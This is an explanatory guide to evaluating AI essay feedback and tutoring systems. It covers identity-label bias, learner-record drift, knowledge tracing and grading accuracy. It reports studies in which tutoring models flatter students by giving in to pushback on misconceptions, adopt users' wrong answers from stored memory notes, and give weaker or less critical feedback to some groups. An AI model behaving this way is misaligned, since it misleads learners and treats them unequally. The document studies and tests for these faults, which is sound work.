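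Withheld criticism can also be hard to notice when a reply contains many corrections. With the label "English language learner", the models often commented on spelling, verbs and apostrophes, but used words such as "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less. A tester who only counted critical comments could miss this, so in step 5 the tester records which problems each reply raises.

The percentages probably overstate the effect somewhat. The researchers chose the words because they differed between versions of this feedback, then measured the shares in the same feedback, so some increase was bound to appear. They also inferred the missing criticism from vocabulary, without having teachers count the problems that each set of comments raised or judge which set would help more. All four models have newer replacements.

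Results for race also depended on the assignment. Only 24–38% of the top words for the identity labels were the same for both essay topics, compared with 63–72% for the other labels. Finding no bias on one assignment is therefore weak evidence that there will be none on the next. Even the label "White" raised the share of words from the list for Black students by about a third, so mentioning any race seems to make the model write more about race.

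When the prompt contained only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, some of the same language appeared, but the differences were smaller and less consistent.

### Gender in the essay and in the prompt

Students also reveal things about themselves in their work. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, compared such clues with a direct statement of gender, using another 600 student essays and six models. In the first experiment, they kept the prompt the same and swapped gendered words in the essays, using a list of 192 word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "cowboys" and "cowgirls". They changed male words to female in 300 essays and female words to male in 300 others. In the second experiment, they kept the essay the same and said in the prompt that it came from John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school.

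The researchers used text embeddings, as Borchers and Shou had done, to measure how much the feedback's meaning changed, and compared the result with 5,000 random shuffles. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | John or Emily in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
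| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Changing male words to female ones had a small effect on the feedback in every model, while the reverse had practically none. Du and colleagues also sent 300 unchanged essays a second time. The distance between the two sets of feedback differed from the shuffled average by at most 0.0003, compared with 0.0075 to 0.0107 for the male-to-female changes. The male-to-female effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

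However, feedback that addresses the student as "Emily" or quotes the word "cowgirls" will differ in meaning from its counterpart even if the advice is identical. This could account for part of the large effect in Llama-3-8B. The prompts also changed the name, the pronouns and the school together, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them.

To find out what had changed, the researchers read examples and counted words in samples of 50 from clearly separated groups of feedback. Feedback had more exclamations and more personal language when the cues were female. The researchers also concluded that feedback for male students gave them more freedom to choose how to revise, with phrases such as "you could". GPT-4o mini's score for such language was 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. The 0.9 gap between John and Emily is thin evidence of bias against girls, because the gap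 between John and Alex is larger and also needs an explanation.

### Tutoring in mathematics and science

Bias can also affect what a tutor does next, which matters more in mathematics than its choice of adjectives. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five models tutor a simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The student's instructions never changed, but the tutor's prompt described the student as a boy or a girl, native-born or an immigrant, a native or non-native English speaker, or from a low-, middle- or high-income family. A language model then judged whether each tutor message identified the mistake, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, gave the student something to do and kept a suitable tone. Its judgements agreed well with those of three human annotators.

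For each question, the researchers subtracted one group's score from the other's and ranked the differences by size. They added up the ranks of the differences that favoured the first group (W⁺) and those that favoured the second (W⁻), and calculated

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻).

An r of 0 means neither group did better overall, and an r of 1 or −1 means every difference favoured the same group. A tester can use this formula in step 6 of the swap test.

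The largest gaps were in physics. For first language, the average size of r was 0.28 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and 0.21 with GPT-5-mini. Gender and family income generally mattered less. In mathematics, the label mostly affected whether the tutor broke the problem into steps and gave the student something concrete to do.

Zhao and colleagues treated 0.10 as the point where a gap matters in practice, but an average near that value is weak evidence of a real gap. They averaged the absolute values of r, so random differences in opposite directions can't cancel out. With 100 questions on which the groups' scores differ, chance alone would give an average of about 0.09. The averages also don't show which group got the better tutoring.

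Names had a clearer effect here than in the essay feedback. Explicit labels barely affected Llama-3.1-8B, but it reached 0.21 in physics when only the name was changed to one suggesting a different gender and ethnicity. A model that passes a test with explicit labels may still be affected by names, so labels and names need separate tests.

### When the profile makes a model agree with a mistake

A profile might also make the feedback less accurate. A sycophantic model tends to agree with people at the expense of the truth, and information about a person could give it more to agree with.

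The evidence from tutoring is mostly about pressure in the conversation. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dialogues in which a student states a misconception, hears the tutor's reply and then pushes back. Both models gave in about 14% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave in most often when students asked it not to tell them they were wrong (18.1%), and Claude when they defended the error with advanced terms that didn't apply (17.9%). The experiment did not vary a stored learner profile, so it doesn't show whether a profile would raise these rates.

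Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, used small language models as learners and larger ones, with up to 32 billion parameters, as teachers. Learners whose teacher also received a user's history gave less accurate answers afterwards, with an average drop of 10.5%. But the questions were general knowledge rather than school exercises, and no real students took part.

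Experiments on general chat provide more evidence, though their results disagree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. When that person's profile came directly before the message, the models were 7 percentage points more likely to leave a claim unchallenged when it needed correcting. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Using a different person's profile made little difference.

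Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that on factual questions, profiles did not systematically make nine models more likely to accept a wrong answer. The user's objection had more influence than the user's identity. Profiles made the models warmer and, when giving personal advice, more willing to question how the user saw the problem. However, Kelley and Riedl assigned the profiles at random, so the profiles had no particular connection with the question. The two results are consistent if a profile mainly causes trouble when it is related to the mistake. In tutoring, the profile often will be related, because a record of past errors is useful when the student makes the same error again.

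Real users' data can also have a large effect, though not in every model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Adding a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro's personal advice 45% more agreeable, but did not significantly change GPT 5.1's. The advice was about people's behaviour, where it is much easier to be polite than in feedback on an equation.

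A short note stored in memory can also preserve a mistake but lose the correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had simulated users express a misconception in one conversation, then tested each model in another. On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 1.1% of the time when it received the whole earlier conversation, and 2.6% to 3.7% when it received notes from a memory system. On moral questions, the rate rose from 5.7% with the whole conversation to between 18% and 41% with notes. Across the models, the rates were lower when the user had accepted the correction in the earlier conversation.

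Models can also be less accurate for some users without agreeing with anything they said. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that three models of the time gave worse answers to people who had less education, spoke weaker English or came from outside the US.

Unlike most of these chats, a feedback prompt can include the correct solution. That should make the model less likely to accept x = 7/3, but it needs testing. One profile could say "Thinks the 3 multiplies only the first term", and another "Has multiplied only the first term, which is an error". The model should give the same verdict with both. A student message such as "Last week you said my method was fine" is also worth adding. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with memory, treats agreeing with an invented memory as a separate fault from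 agreeing with a false fact.

### When a difference is good teaching

A learner's profile is supposed to change some of the feedback, and models may even adapt too little. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared six models with an expert teacher in three writing courses. From one draft to the next, the teacher significantly changed how often they made five types of comment. The best model did so for three types, and some models did so for none.

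Tone can reasonably vary as well. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a set of mathematics tutoring tests, rewards a model for being warm with an anxious beginner and brief with an advanced student in a hurry. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that harsh correction can discourage some learners, and object only when a tutor is vague about a mistake it should correct. Tan and colleagues want designers of these systems to state openly how feedback should adapt to differences between students, rather than ignore those differences.

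All this is a good argument against requiring identical feedback, but it doesn't justify the way the labels changed the feedback on the essays. A race label is not evidence that a student needs less criticism. Human teachers' behaviour isn't a safe standard either, since research has found the same excess praise and withheld criticism in their comments.

The most useful check is whether the model simplifies its feedback or the student's work. Short sentences and numbered steps can help a student with a reading difficulty understand a comment about weak evidence. In Tan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's feedback to a student labelled "learning disability" was instead to split a sentence so that the argument would be "easier to follow". That may be sound advice for a particular sentence, but if the label regularly produces it in place of comments on the argument, the model is applying a lower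 standard to the student's work.

A tester can apply this check with the teacher's list of problems from step 3. The feedback has adapted usefully if it still raises the most important problem, leaves the thinking to the student, and differs because of something this student has done or needs. Extra help can be right for a student who has failed at the same step several times, but it should decrease once the student succeeds. Expectations have dropped if the feedback no longer raises the most important problem, or if the model does the decisive step because of a group label, even if the wording is kind.

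### Two profiles for the same equation

Suppose two students hand in 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 and x = 7/3. Both profiles mention the same error on two earlier exercises, and the second adds "English language learner". The teacher decides that this label may change only the language of the feedback. The tester generates 20 replies with the first profile, another 20 with the same profile to measure chance, and 20 with the second. These results are invented:

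| What the reply does | First profile (of 20) | First profile again (of 20) | With "English language learner" (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that 7/3 is wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Places the error in the first line | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Keeps every sentence under 12 words | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Writes out the corrected line, 6x + 12 − 2 = 16 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Gives a way to catch the error next time | 14 | 13 | 5 |

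The feedback is equally accurate in all three columns, and the teacher wanted the shorter sentences. The problem is in the last two rows. Half of the replies to the language learner do the decisive step for the student, and few offer a method for next time. Gaps as wide as those between the first and third columns would each appear by chance in fewer than two tests in a hundred. The feedback reflects lowered expectations, since nothing in the record suggests that this student is worse at algebra.

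The obvious fix is to replace the label with what the teacher meant by it: "Use everyday words and sentences under 12 words." The tester then runs the third set again. If the sentences stay short and the values in the last two rows return to about 2 and 14, the new instruction can stay. The tester still has to try other work, including correct answers, because 60 replies to one equation show only how the model handles that equation.

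### Details to leave out

Race, gender, immigration status, family income and medical diagnoses should stay out of the prompt. They are sensitive, rarely help a model interpret a wrong answer, and can distort the feedback. They can also be wrong. When Zhao and colleagues gave the tutor a different gender from the one in the student's own instructions, the gender gaps in teaching were larger in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. Attendance and disciplinary records should also stay out of the prompt. Teachers' free-text notes need particular care because they may contain any of these details.

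The model can write a placeholder for the student's name, and the program can insert the name afterwards. The feedback is just as personal, and the name never reaches the company that runs the model.

A school that buys a system may not know what its prompts contain. Tan and colleagues point out that a feedback tool can receive student details through its connection to the school's learning platform, and that most companies don't disclose their prompts. The school should ask to see several complete prompts filled in with the profiles of invented students.

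Students write about their lives, so removing the fields won't remove every clue to their identity, and the models in Du and colleagues' study reacted to even a few changed words. The school therefore also has to compare the feedback that real groups of students receive. It needs some identity data for that, which it can store where the feedback program can't access it.

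## Keeping the learner record correct from one session to the next

A learner record with no group labels can still be wrong about the student. One incorrect entry can affect the feedback for weeks, even if each message looks sound to a teacher who reads it on its own.

Suppose the student who got x = 7/3 did so in session 1. It was the third exercise in which this student multiplied only the first term in the brackets. In session 2, the student solves four equations with brackets correctly and without help, and checks each answer by putting it back into the equation. In session 3, the task is 2(3x + 5) − 4 = 18. The student writes 6x + 10 − 4 = 18, then 6x + 6 = 18, then 6x = 24, then x = 4. The student expanded the brackets correctly but added 6 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it. The answer should be x = 2.

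With a correct record, a good reply would be "Your brackets are right. Look at the step after 6x + 6 = 18, then check your answer the way you did last time." The replies in the table are worse because of drift, a change in the feedback or the estimate of a learner that the learner's work does not justify.

| Cause of drift | What happens before session 3 | The reply in session 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong inference | The student logs off after session 1 because the lesson is over, and the model writes "Gives up when corrected" in the record | Gives away the line 6x = 12 to avoid discouraging the student |
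| An entry that nobody retires | "Multiplies only the first term in the brackets" stays in the profile after session 2 | Points out the error, then sets more practice on brackets |
| A lost detail | A summary shortens session 2 to "Practised brackets" | Explains the step at length and leaves out the check the student already knows |
| A new model or prompt | The record is correct, but the new model treats three old errors as a current habit | Starts with a reminder about the first line, which is right |

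All four replies can be right that 6x = 24 is wrong, so only someone who knows the earlier sessions would notice a problem. A wrong inference in the record can be especially hard to remove. If the system keeps supplying the decisive line, the student never gets to find it alone, and no evidence against the inference is recorded.

### How knowledge tracing updates an estimate

A program can stop old errors from counting forever by calculating its estimate of each skill from the student's answers. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson published in 1994, assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and tracks the probability that they have. It also uses the chance that a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly (slip), the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it answers correctly (guess), and the chance that such a student masters it during the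 exercise (the learning rate).

Suppose mastery is 0.5, slip 0.1, guess 0.2 and the learning rate 0.1. After a correct answer, the program first works out how likely it is that the answer came from mastery and not from a lucky guess:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

It then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill: 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.1 ≈ 0.84. After a wrong answer, the same two steps give

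(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11

and then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.1 ≈ 0.20.

For the student with the equations, three wrong answers lower the estimate for brackets from 0.5 to 0.20, 0.13 and then 0.12. Four correct answers in session 2 raise it to 0.43, 0.80, 0.95 and then 0.99. By session 3 the bracket errors hardly affect the estimate, although nobody has deleted them. But it doesn't show which mistake the student used to make. This version also has no term for forgetting, so the estimate would still be 0.99 after a summer without practice.

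An update goes in the wrong direction if the estimate falls after a correct answer or rises after a wrong one. If a correct answer lowered this student's estimate from 0.5 to 0.4, the tutor would offer more help just after the student had shown less need for it. But a rise after a wrong answer isn't always a fault. With the numbers above, a wrong answer raises an estimate of 0.10 to 0.11 because the learning step adds slightly more than the mistake takes away.

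### Can a language model do this job?

In December 2025, Hooshyar and colleagues compared a language model with deep knowledge tracing, in which a small neural network learns from many students' answers how mastery changes. After each answer, the network gives a probability for every skill. They used 2009–10 data from ASSISTments, a mathematics platform for US schools. After cleaning, the data contained 450,146 answers from 7,981 students on 149 skills. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on 724 others.

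Hooshyar and colleagues tested the language model Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning (extra training) on the same student data that deep knowledge tracing had used. For each prediction, the model received the student's earlier results as a list of quiz numbers, skill names and the words "Correct" or "Incorrect", and had to output 1 or 0 for the next answer. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

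| Measure | Deep knowledge tracing | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of predictions | 75% | 64% | 72% |
| Early errors, students with steady results | 30% | 39% | 36% |
| Early errors, students with changeable results | 31% | 41% | 33% |
| Updates in the wrong direction | 41% | 50% | 45% |
| Average change in the estimate per attempt | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
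| Training time | 51 seconds | None | 198 hours |

Without fine-tuning, the language model predicted only 20% of the wrong answers, and its updates went in the right direction about half the time. Fine-tuning improved both results but made the estimates less stable. When one student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers, the fine-tuned model's estimate rose after the first answer, fell to 50% after the second and returned to 85% after the third. A tutor relying on it could have started an unnecessary explanation after the second correct answer. Training also took 198 hours on two high-end graphics processors, while deep knowledge tracing trained on a much smaller one.

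Early errors in estimating what a student knows can lead a tutor to give the wrong help before it has much evidence to correct the estimate. Models built specifically to track student knowledge also make these errors. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) measured predictions for students' first attempts at a skill. Bayesian knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, and deep knowledge tracing reached 0.64. From the third attempt on, the models performed about equally well. A tutor should therefore treat its estimate for a new student as little more than a starting guess.

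Hooshyar and colleagues concluded that language models alone can't provide the stable assessment that tutoring requires, but they acknowledge that they tested only one language model on one dataset. Their direction measure is also questionable, since even the better performer, deep knowledge tracing, updated its estimates in the wrong direction 41% of the time. Some of those updates may have been reasonable, because deep knowledge tracing also learns from answers on other skills between two attempts at the same one. The biggest limitation is that the language model was never given the text of a question, only labels such as "Quiz 3950" that gave it nothing to reason about.

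Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025), in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, tested how much the text of the questions matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on 1.9 million answers from the Eedi platform. Its AUC was 0.90 with the full text of the questions and 0.77 with question numbers alone, compared with 0.73 for deep knowledge tracing. A specialised model that also received the question text reached only 0.72, so the language model's earlier training seems to have helped it use the text. The language model predicted answers to questions absent from its training data as well as it predicted answers to familiar ones. But Norris and colleagues did not test whether its estimates moved in the right direction from one answer to the next.

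The question text helps much less without fine-tuning. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) gave four open models the questions and each student's history, and the best model predicted 56.2% of answers correctly. Predicting that every answer would be correct would have scored 51.3%. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with specialised ones on answers from an online learning platform. GPT-4o mini scored 58.6%, Qwen2.5-7B 64.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%, the same as a baseline that ignored the individual student. Three specialised models scored between 71.8% and 72.8%, and a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters scored 71.0%.

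The specialised models are also cheaper. Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimated that 40 predictions a year for each of 100,000 students would cost less than $2 with a specialised model and between $1,230 and $24,741 with a language model.

Hooshyar and colleagues' conclusion is therefore well supported for small language models without fine-tuning. It is too broad for fine-tuned ones, which can at least predict answers very well when they have the question text. However, fine-tuning turns the language model into a learner model, which needs the same student data and testing as any other. For a school or a small company, it makes more sense to calculate the estimate with a cheap specialised model and use the language model only for the writing.

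### Combining the two

*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes how this division of labour could work after a wrong answer. The learner model estimates whether the error was a slip or a sign that the student hasn't mastered the skill. The language model then generates a few questions, such as "Can you walk through how you got that answer?", to help identify the misconception. If mastery is probably low and several misconceptions are likely, the student gets a worked example followed by a similar problem with plenty of help. A student with moderate mastery gets a hint. In both cases, the language model words the help, but the estimates determine how much the student gets.

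*IntelliCode* (2025), a system in which several tutoring agents share one learner record, uses a simpler rule for its estimates. A correct answer closes part of the gap between the current estimate and 1, and a wrong answer removes part of the estimate. Correct answers to harder questions raise it more. The system also subtracts for hints and slow answers, so a correct answer after many hints can lower the estimate. By Hooshyar and colleagues' measure, that would be an update in the wrong direction, though a teacher might well agree with the lower estimate.

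Language models can also contribute to the prediction. *HISE-KT* (2025) combines a language model with a network of links between students, questions and skills, and it beat deep knowledge tracing on four datasets without fine-tuning. In *MERIT*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave an unmodified language model a structured memory of past learning and reached the best results so far on several real datasets. Deep knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.75 in the *HISE-KT* comparison but 0.83 in Hooshyar and colleagues' study, which used data from the same platform. How researchers select and clean the data evidently makes a large difference, so scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other.

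Better predictions improve feedback only if the tutor uses them. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Only 20 had an explicit estimate of the learner, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. Just nine also had a stated teaching strategy and measured some result for the learner or the task.

### Memory over many sessions

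Many tutoring systems keep the learner record as text notes that a language model writes and later retrieves. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, identifies two ways such notes go wrong in education. The system may keep treating a skill as mastered after the student has forgotten it. Or it may overwrite a misconception without checking that the student has corrected it, and so record a success that never happened. The survey found that researchers have paid little attention to checking new entries before saving them, or to restoring a record after a mistake.

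Students rarely announce that an entry is out of date. After session 2, the student with the equations doesn't say "I no longer make that bracket mistake", so the system has to infer it from the four correct answers. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference in 400 everyday situations. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop suggesting cycling routes. The best model gave acceptable responses to 55.2% of the test questions. Models often retrieved the new fact but still acted on the old one, especially when the user's question assumed that nothing had changed.

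When Chao and colleagues' own prototype saves a new fact, it looks for older entries that the fact affects. That approach suits tutoring, where the program can check every new answer against the entries for the same skill. The test involved general assistants, however, and lessons may be easier because a right or wrong answer is a clearer signal than a passing remark. Earlier memory tests were also rather undemanding. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), one well-known test spread its updates over at most two sessions and another over three, while a student may use a tutor every week for a year.

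Longer tests in education have given disappointing results. *RegulaTutor* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 cases, each with a learner history of 199 records. The model had to find facts in the history, diagnose the learner's difficulty and teach. GPT-5.6-sol on its own got 54.9% of the facts and 37.7% of the diagnoses right. Edtech Insiders, in *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, reports on a test with simulated learners over 30 days, in which almost no combination of model and software, including those with GPT-5.5, kept up good tutoring. Adak and colleagues cite a study in which tutors instructed to keep to a certain proficiency level moved away from it during long conversations.

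RegulaTutor, the system that Li and colleagues built, links each claim about a learner to the records behind it. The claim also carries a note of how uncertain it is and which conclusions to avoid. Repeated errors on one concept, for instance, can justify a step-by-step explanation but not the conclusion that the student lacks motivation. The same software had very different effects on different models:

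| Model | Facts found, alone | Facts found, with RegulaTutor | Correct diagnoses, alone | Correct diagnoses, with RegulaTutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.4% | 75.6% | 45.5% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 41.5% | 52.3% | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 56.4% | 48.9% | 29.3% | 42.2% |

A school that switched from one of these models to another could therefore get worse diagnoses from the same learner record, and no single message would reveal the decline.

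### A procedure for keeping the record

The following five steps deal with all four causes of drift.

The tutoring program should save each task with the date, the student's lines, any help given, and the versions of the model and the prompt. Summaries can help keep the prompt short, but the program should always make them from this stored evidence. If it summarises an earlier summary instead, it can't recover details that the earlier one left out.

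**2. Separate observation from inference.** "Multiplied only the first term on 3 March" is an observation that anyone can check. "Thinks the 3 applies only to the first term" is an inference, and the student may simply have been careless. Each inference should list the observations behind it. For this student, the record could look like this after session 2:

| Date | Kind | Entry | Based on | Status |
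|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Observation | Wrote 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 as 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 | Student's first line | Permanent |
| 3 March | Inference | Habitually skips the second term in brackets | Three exercises up to 3 March | Retired on 10 March |
| 10 March | Observation | Solved four equations with brackets without help and checked each answer | Student's work | Permanent |
| 10 March | Estimate | Mastery of brackets: 0.99 | Seven answers | Check again after a long break |

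To add "Gives up when corrected" to the learner record, a model would have to cite supporting evidence, and a single early logout would clearly be weak support.

**3. Entries should expire.** An inference should leave the profile after enough contrary evidence, or after a fixed time with no evidence. Four unaided correct answers and six weeks, respectively, would be reasonable starting values, but a teacher should adjust them to the subject. Entries about strengths should expire too, because students forget. After a long break, the tutor can set one short exercise before relying on an old estimate of mastery. Expired inferences stay in the archive but are no longer included in the prompt.

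**4. The teacher and the student should be able to correct entries.** Both should see the program's inferences in plain language and be able to dispute them. The program can leave a disputed entry out of the prompt until somebody has checked it. If a student says "I understand brackets now", the tutor can offer an exercise on brackets and record the result, which is fairer than either ignoring the student or taking the statement as proof. When somebody removes a wrong observation, such as an answer that another student gave, the program must also recalculate every estimate that used it.

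Whenever the model, the prompt or the summarising method changes, developers should run a few dozen stored student histories through the new version in order and compare the record after every session with the one from the old version. The histories should include some in which a student improved, relapsed or returned after a break. A teacher should look at every inference that has appeared or disappeared. Running each version several times will show which differences are due to chance.

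Replaying the feedback is more difficult because the student's next line was a response to the old reply. If the new version gives a different reply, the rest of the stored session no longer fits. TutorMoments (Ai2, 2026), a test based on real one-to-one mathematics sessions, avoids this problem. Experienced teachers mark the moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and leaving more of the reasoning to the student. The program replays the session up to one of these moments, then the new model takes over as tutor and another language model plays the student. A school can leave out the simulated student and have a teacher judge only the first new reply.

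Some of the histories should be set aside for the final check. Li and colleagues trained a small model in three rounds and tested each version on the same 100 cases, where its score for finding facts rose from 70.7% to 83.3%. On the separate set of 1,000 cases, with the same surrounding software, the score fell from 56.2% to 43.7%, so choosing a version from the 100 cases alone would have meant installing the worse one.

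## Supplying subject material and counting factual errors

Even with a correct learner record, a model may fail to solve the equation, read the student's working or explain the rule. To help with these tasks, designers put subject material in the prompt, usually starting with a correct solution.

### What a correct solution prevents

If the prompt contains a solution, the model can compare the student's work with it instead of solving the problem itself. For 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16, the solution has 6x + 12 where the student has 6x + 4, which shows both that the student made an error and where.

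Most evidence on how much supplying subject material helps comes from marking, where the difference from a human's mark is easy to measure. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared LLMs' marking when they were given no solution, the official solution or a deliberately false one. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the available marks.

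| Model | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Supplying the official solution helped every model, but supplying a false solution was at least twice as bad as supplying none. The models often gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from the false solution. A second person should therefore work through every task before its solution goes into a prompt.

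Leaving the solution out can also make a model too generous. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a small Gemini model marked computer science exams about 1.8 points too low on average when it was given the solution, and about 3.3 points too high when it wasn't. In feedback, the same fault would mean praising work that contains a mistake.

### The Munich statistics exam

Herklotz and colleagues looked for the errors that remain when a model has the lecturers' solutions. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich took a 38-task mock exam in German. GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model, wrote 2,389 feedback messages.

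The researcher who grades the course's real exam read every message and flagged anything that could mislead or confuse a first-semester student. A second researcher checked the flagged messages. The broad definition of an error raises the count, but nobody rechecked the messages the first researcher passed.

They found errors in 167 messages, or 7.0%. These were the most common:

| Task | Messages | What went wrong |
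|---|---|---|
| Finding quartiles | 34 | Used the table from an earlier exercise instead of the new one |
| Predicting holiday spending | 30 | Treated "has children: yes or no" as the number of children |
| Calculating chi-squared | 14 | Showed one valid formula but explained another |
| Interpreting a regression coefficient | 10 | Rejected correct answers over 0.3021 euros versus 30 cents |
| Two tasks on averages | 8 | Confused ordinal data, which have an order, with nominal data, which don't |
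| Choosing a correlation measure | 6 | Implied that Spearman's correlation works only for continuous data |

The rest included wrong German words and a few invented details, such as birds and fish in a question about cats and dogs. The wrong words are easy to spot, but a beginner is unlikely to notice when a fluent explanation of ordinal data is false.

Errors were spread very unevenly across tasks. Thirteen tasks had none, while almost half of all students received the wrong-table message. Four trial replies to each task would have had roughly a 90% chance of exposing each of the two worst problems before any student saw them.

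Errors were also more common in feedback on wrong answers (137 messages, about 11%) than in feedback on right ones (30 messages, 2.6%). A gap is plausible because explaining a mistake is harder than confirming a correct answer, but it may be smaller than these figures suggest. Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025) mention in *Beyond Correctness* that GPT-4 also scored the answers on this platform. If the split follows those scores, some correct answers that GPT-4 rejected are counted as wrong.

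The researchers also sorted 276 messages on four of the tasks by the kind of feedback they contained.

| What the feedback does | Messages that include it | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why the answer is right or wrong | 97% | 43% |
| Gives the verdict | 90% | 13% |
| Praises the student | 68% | 3% |
| Comments on the learning process or suggests a strategy | 60% | 16% |
| Explains the underlying concept | 44% | 21% |
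| Helps students check their own work | 21% | 4% |

Students with the same score did not always get comparable guidance. In one task, students had to select every measure of central tendency, and several chose the mean and the median but missed the mode. One of them received definitions of all three measures. Another was told only that the mode was missing and to "check all options carefully". Herklotz and colleagues chose these examples to show the range of feedback, so the examples don't show how often such differences occur.

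In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful. These ratings don't show that the feedback was accurate, because students couldn't take into account errors they hadn't noticed.

### What other material adds

A **marking guide** lists what earns credit and which alternatives are acceptable. Listing both 0.3021 euros and 30 cents as correct would probably have prevented the ten rejected answers, and the guide could also have named both chi-squared methods. A general instruction can also allow for valid alternatives. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) gave a calculus tutor built on GPT-5.6 Sol a reference solution, but told it to follow the learner's own method if that was valid. They caution that a reference solution doesn't guarantee that the tutor's checks are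 right.

Marking guides don't always help. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, removing the guidelines raised Gemini 3 Flash's average error from 1.23 to 1.60 points but made no difference to the smaller model's. *SEFORA* (2026) found that adding a rubric barely changed the quality of essay feedback, partly because the rubrics mostly covered whether drafts were on task, and they usually were.

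A marking guide can also lead a model to credit keywords instead of understanding. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a detailed marking guide for a computer graphics exam. On two questions about how surfaces reflect light, the model credited answers that used words such as "smooth" and "rough" without explaining the mechanism. The guide should therefore include an example answer that uses the right words but deserves no credit.

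A list of misconceptions helps the model explain why a student went wrong. One tutor in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) picks likely misconceptions from a list its instructors wrote, then writes feedback on them. This limits the model to causes that teachers recognise, but it can't cover a mistake that nobody listed. Suppose the list contains only the bracket error and a student goes from 6x + 6 = 18 to 6x = 24. A model that has to choose from the list may identify a bracket error even though the student handled the brackets correctly. The list needs the options "none of these" and "the work doesn't show why".

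**Retrieval** adds passages from course texts to the model's prompt. The program splits the texts into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Borchers and Shou used to compare replies. It converts the student's question or answer in the same way and selects the passages with the most similar embeddings. A good passage on ordinal data could have prevented the false explanations in Munich. Retrieval also keeps the model to the course's terms and methods.

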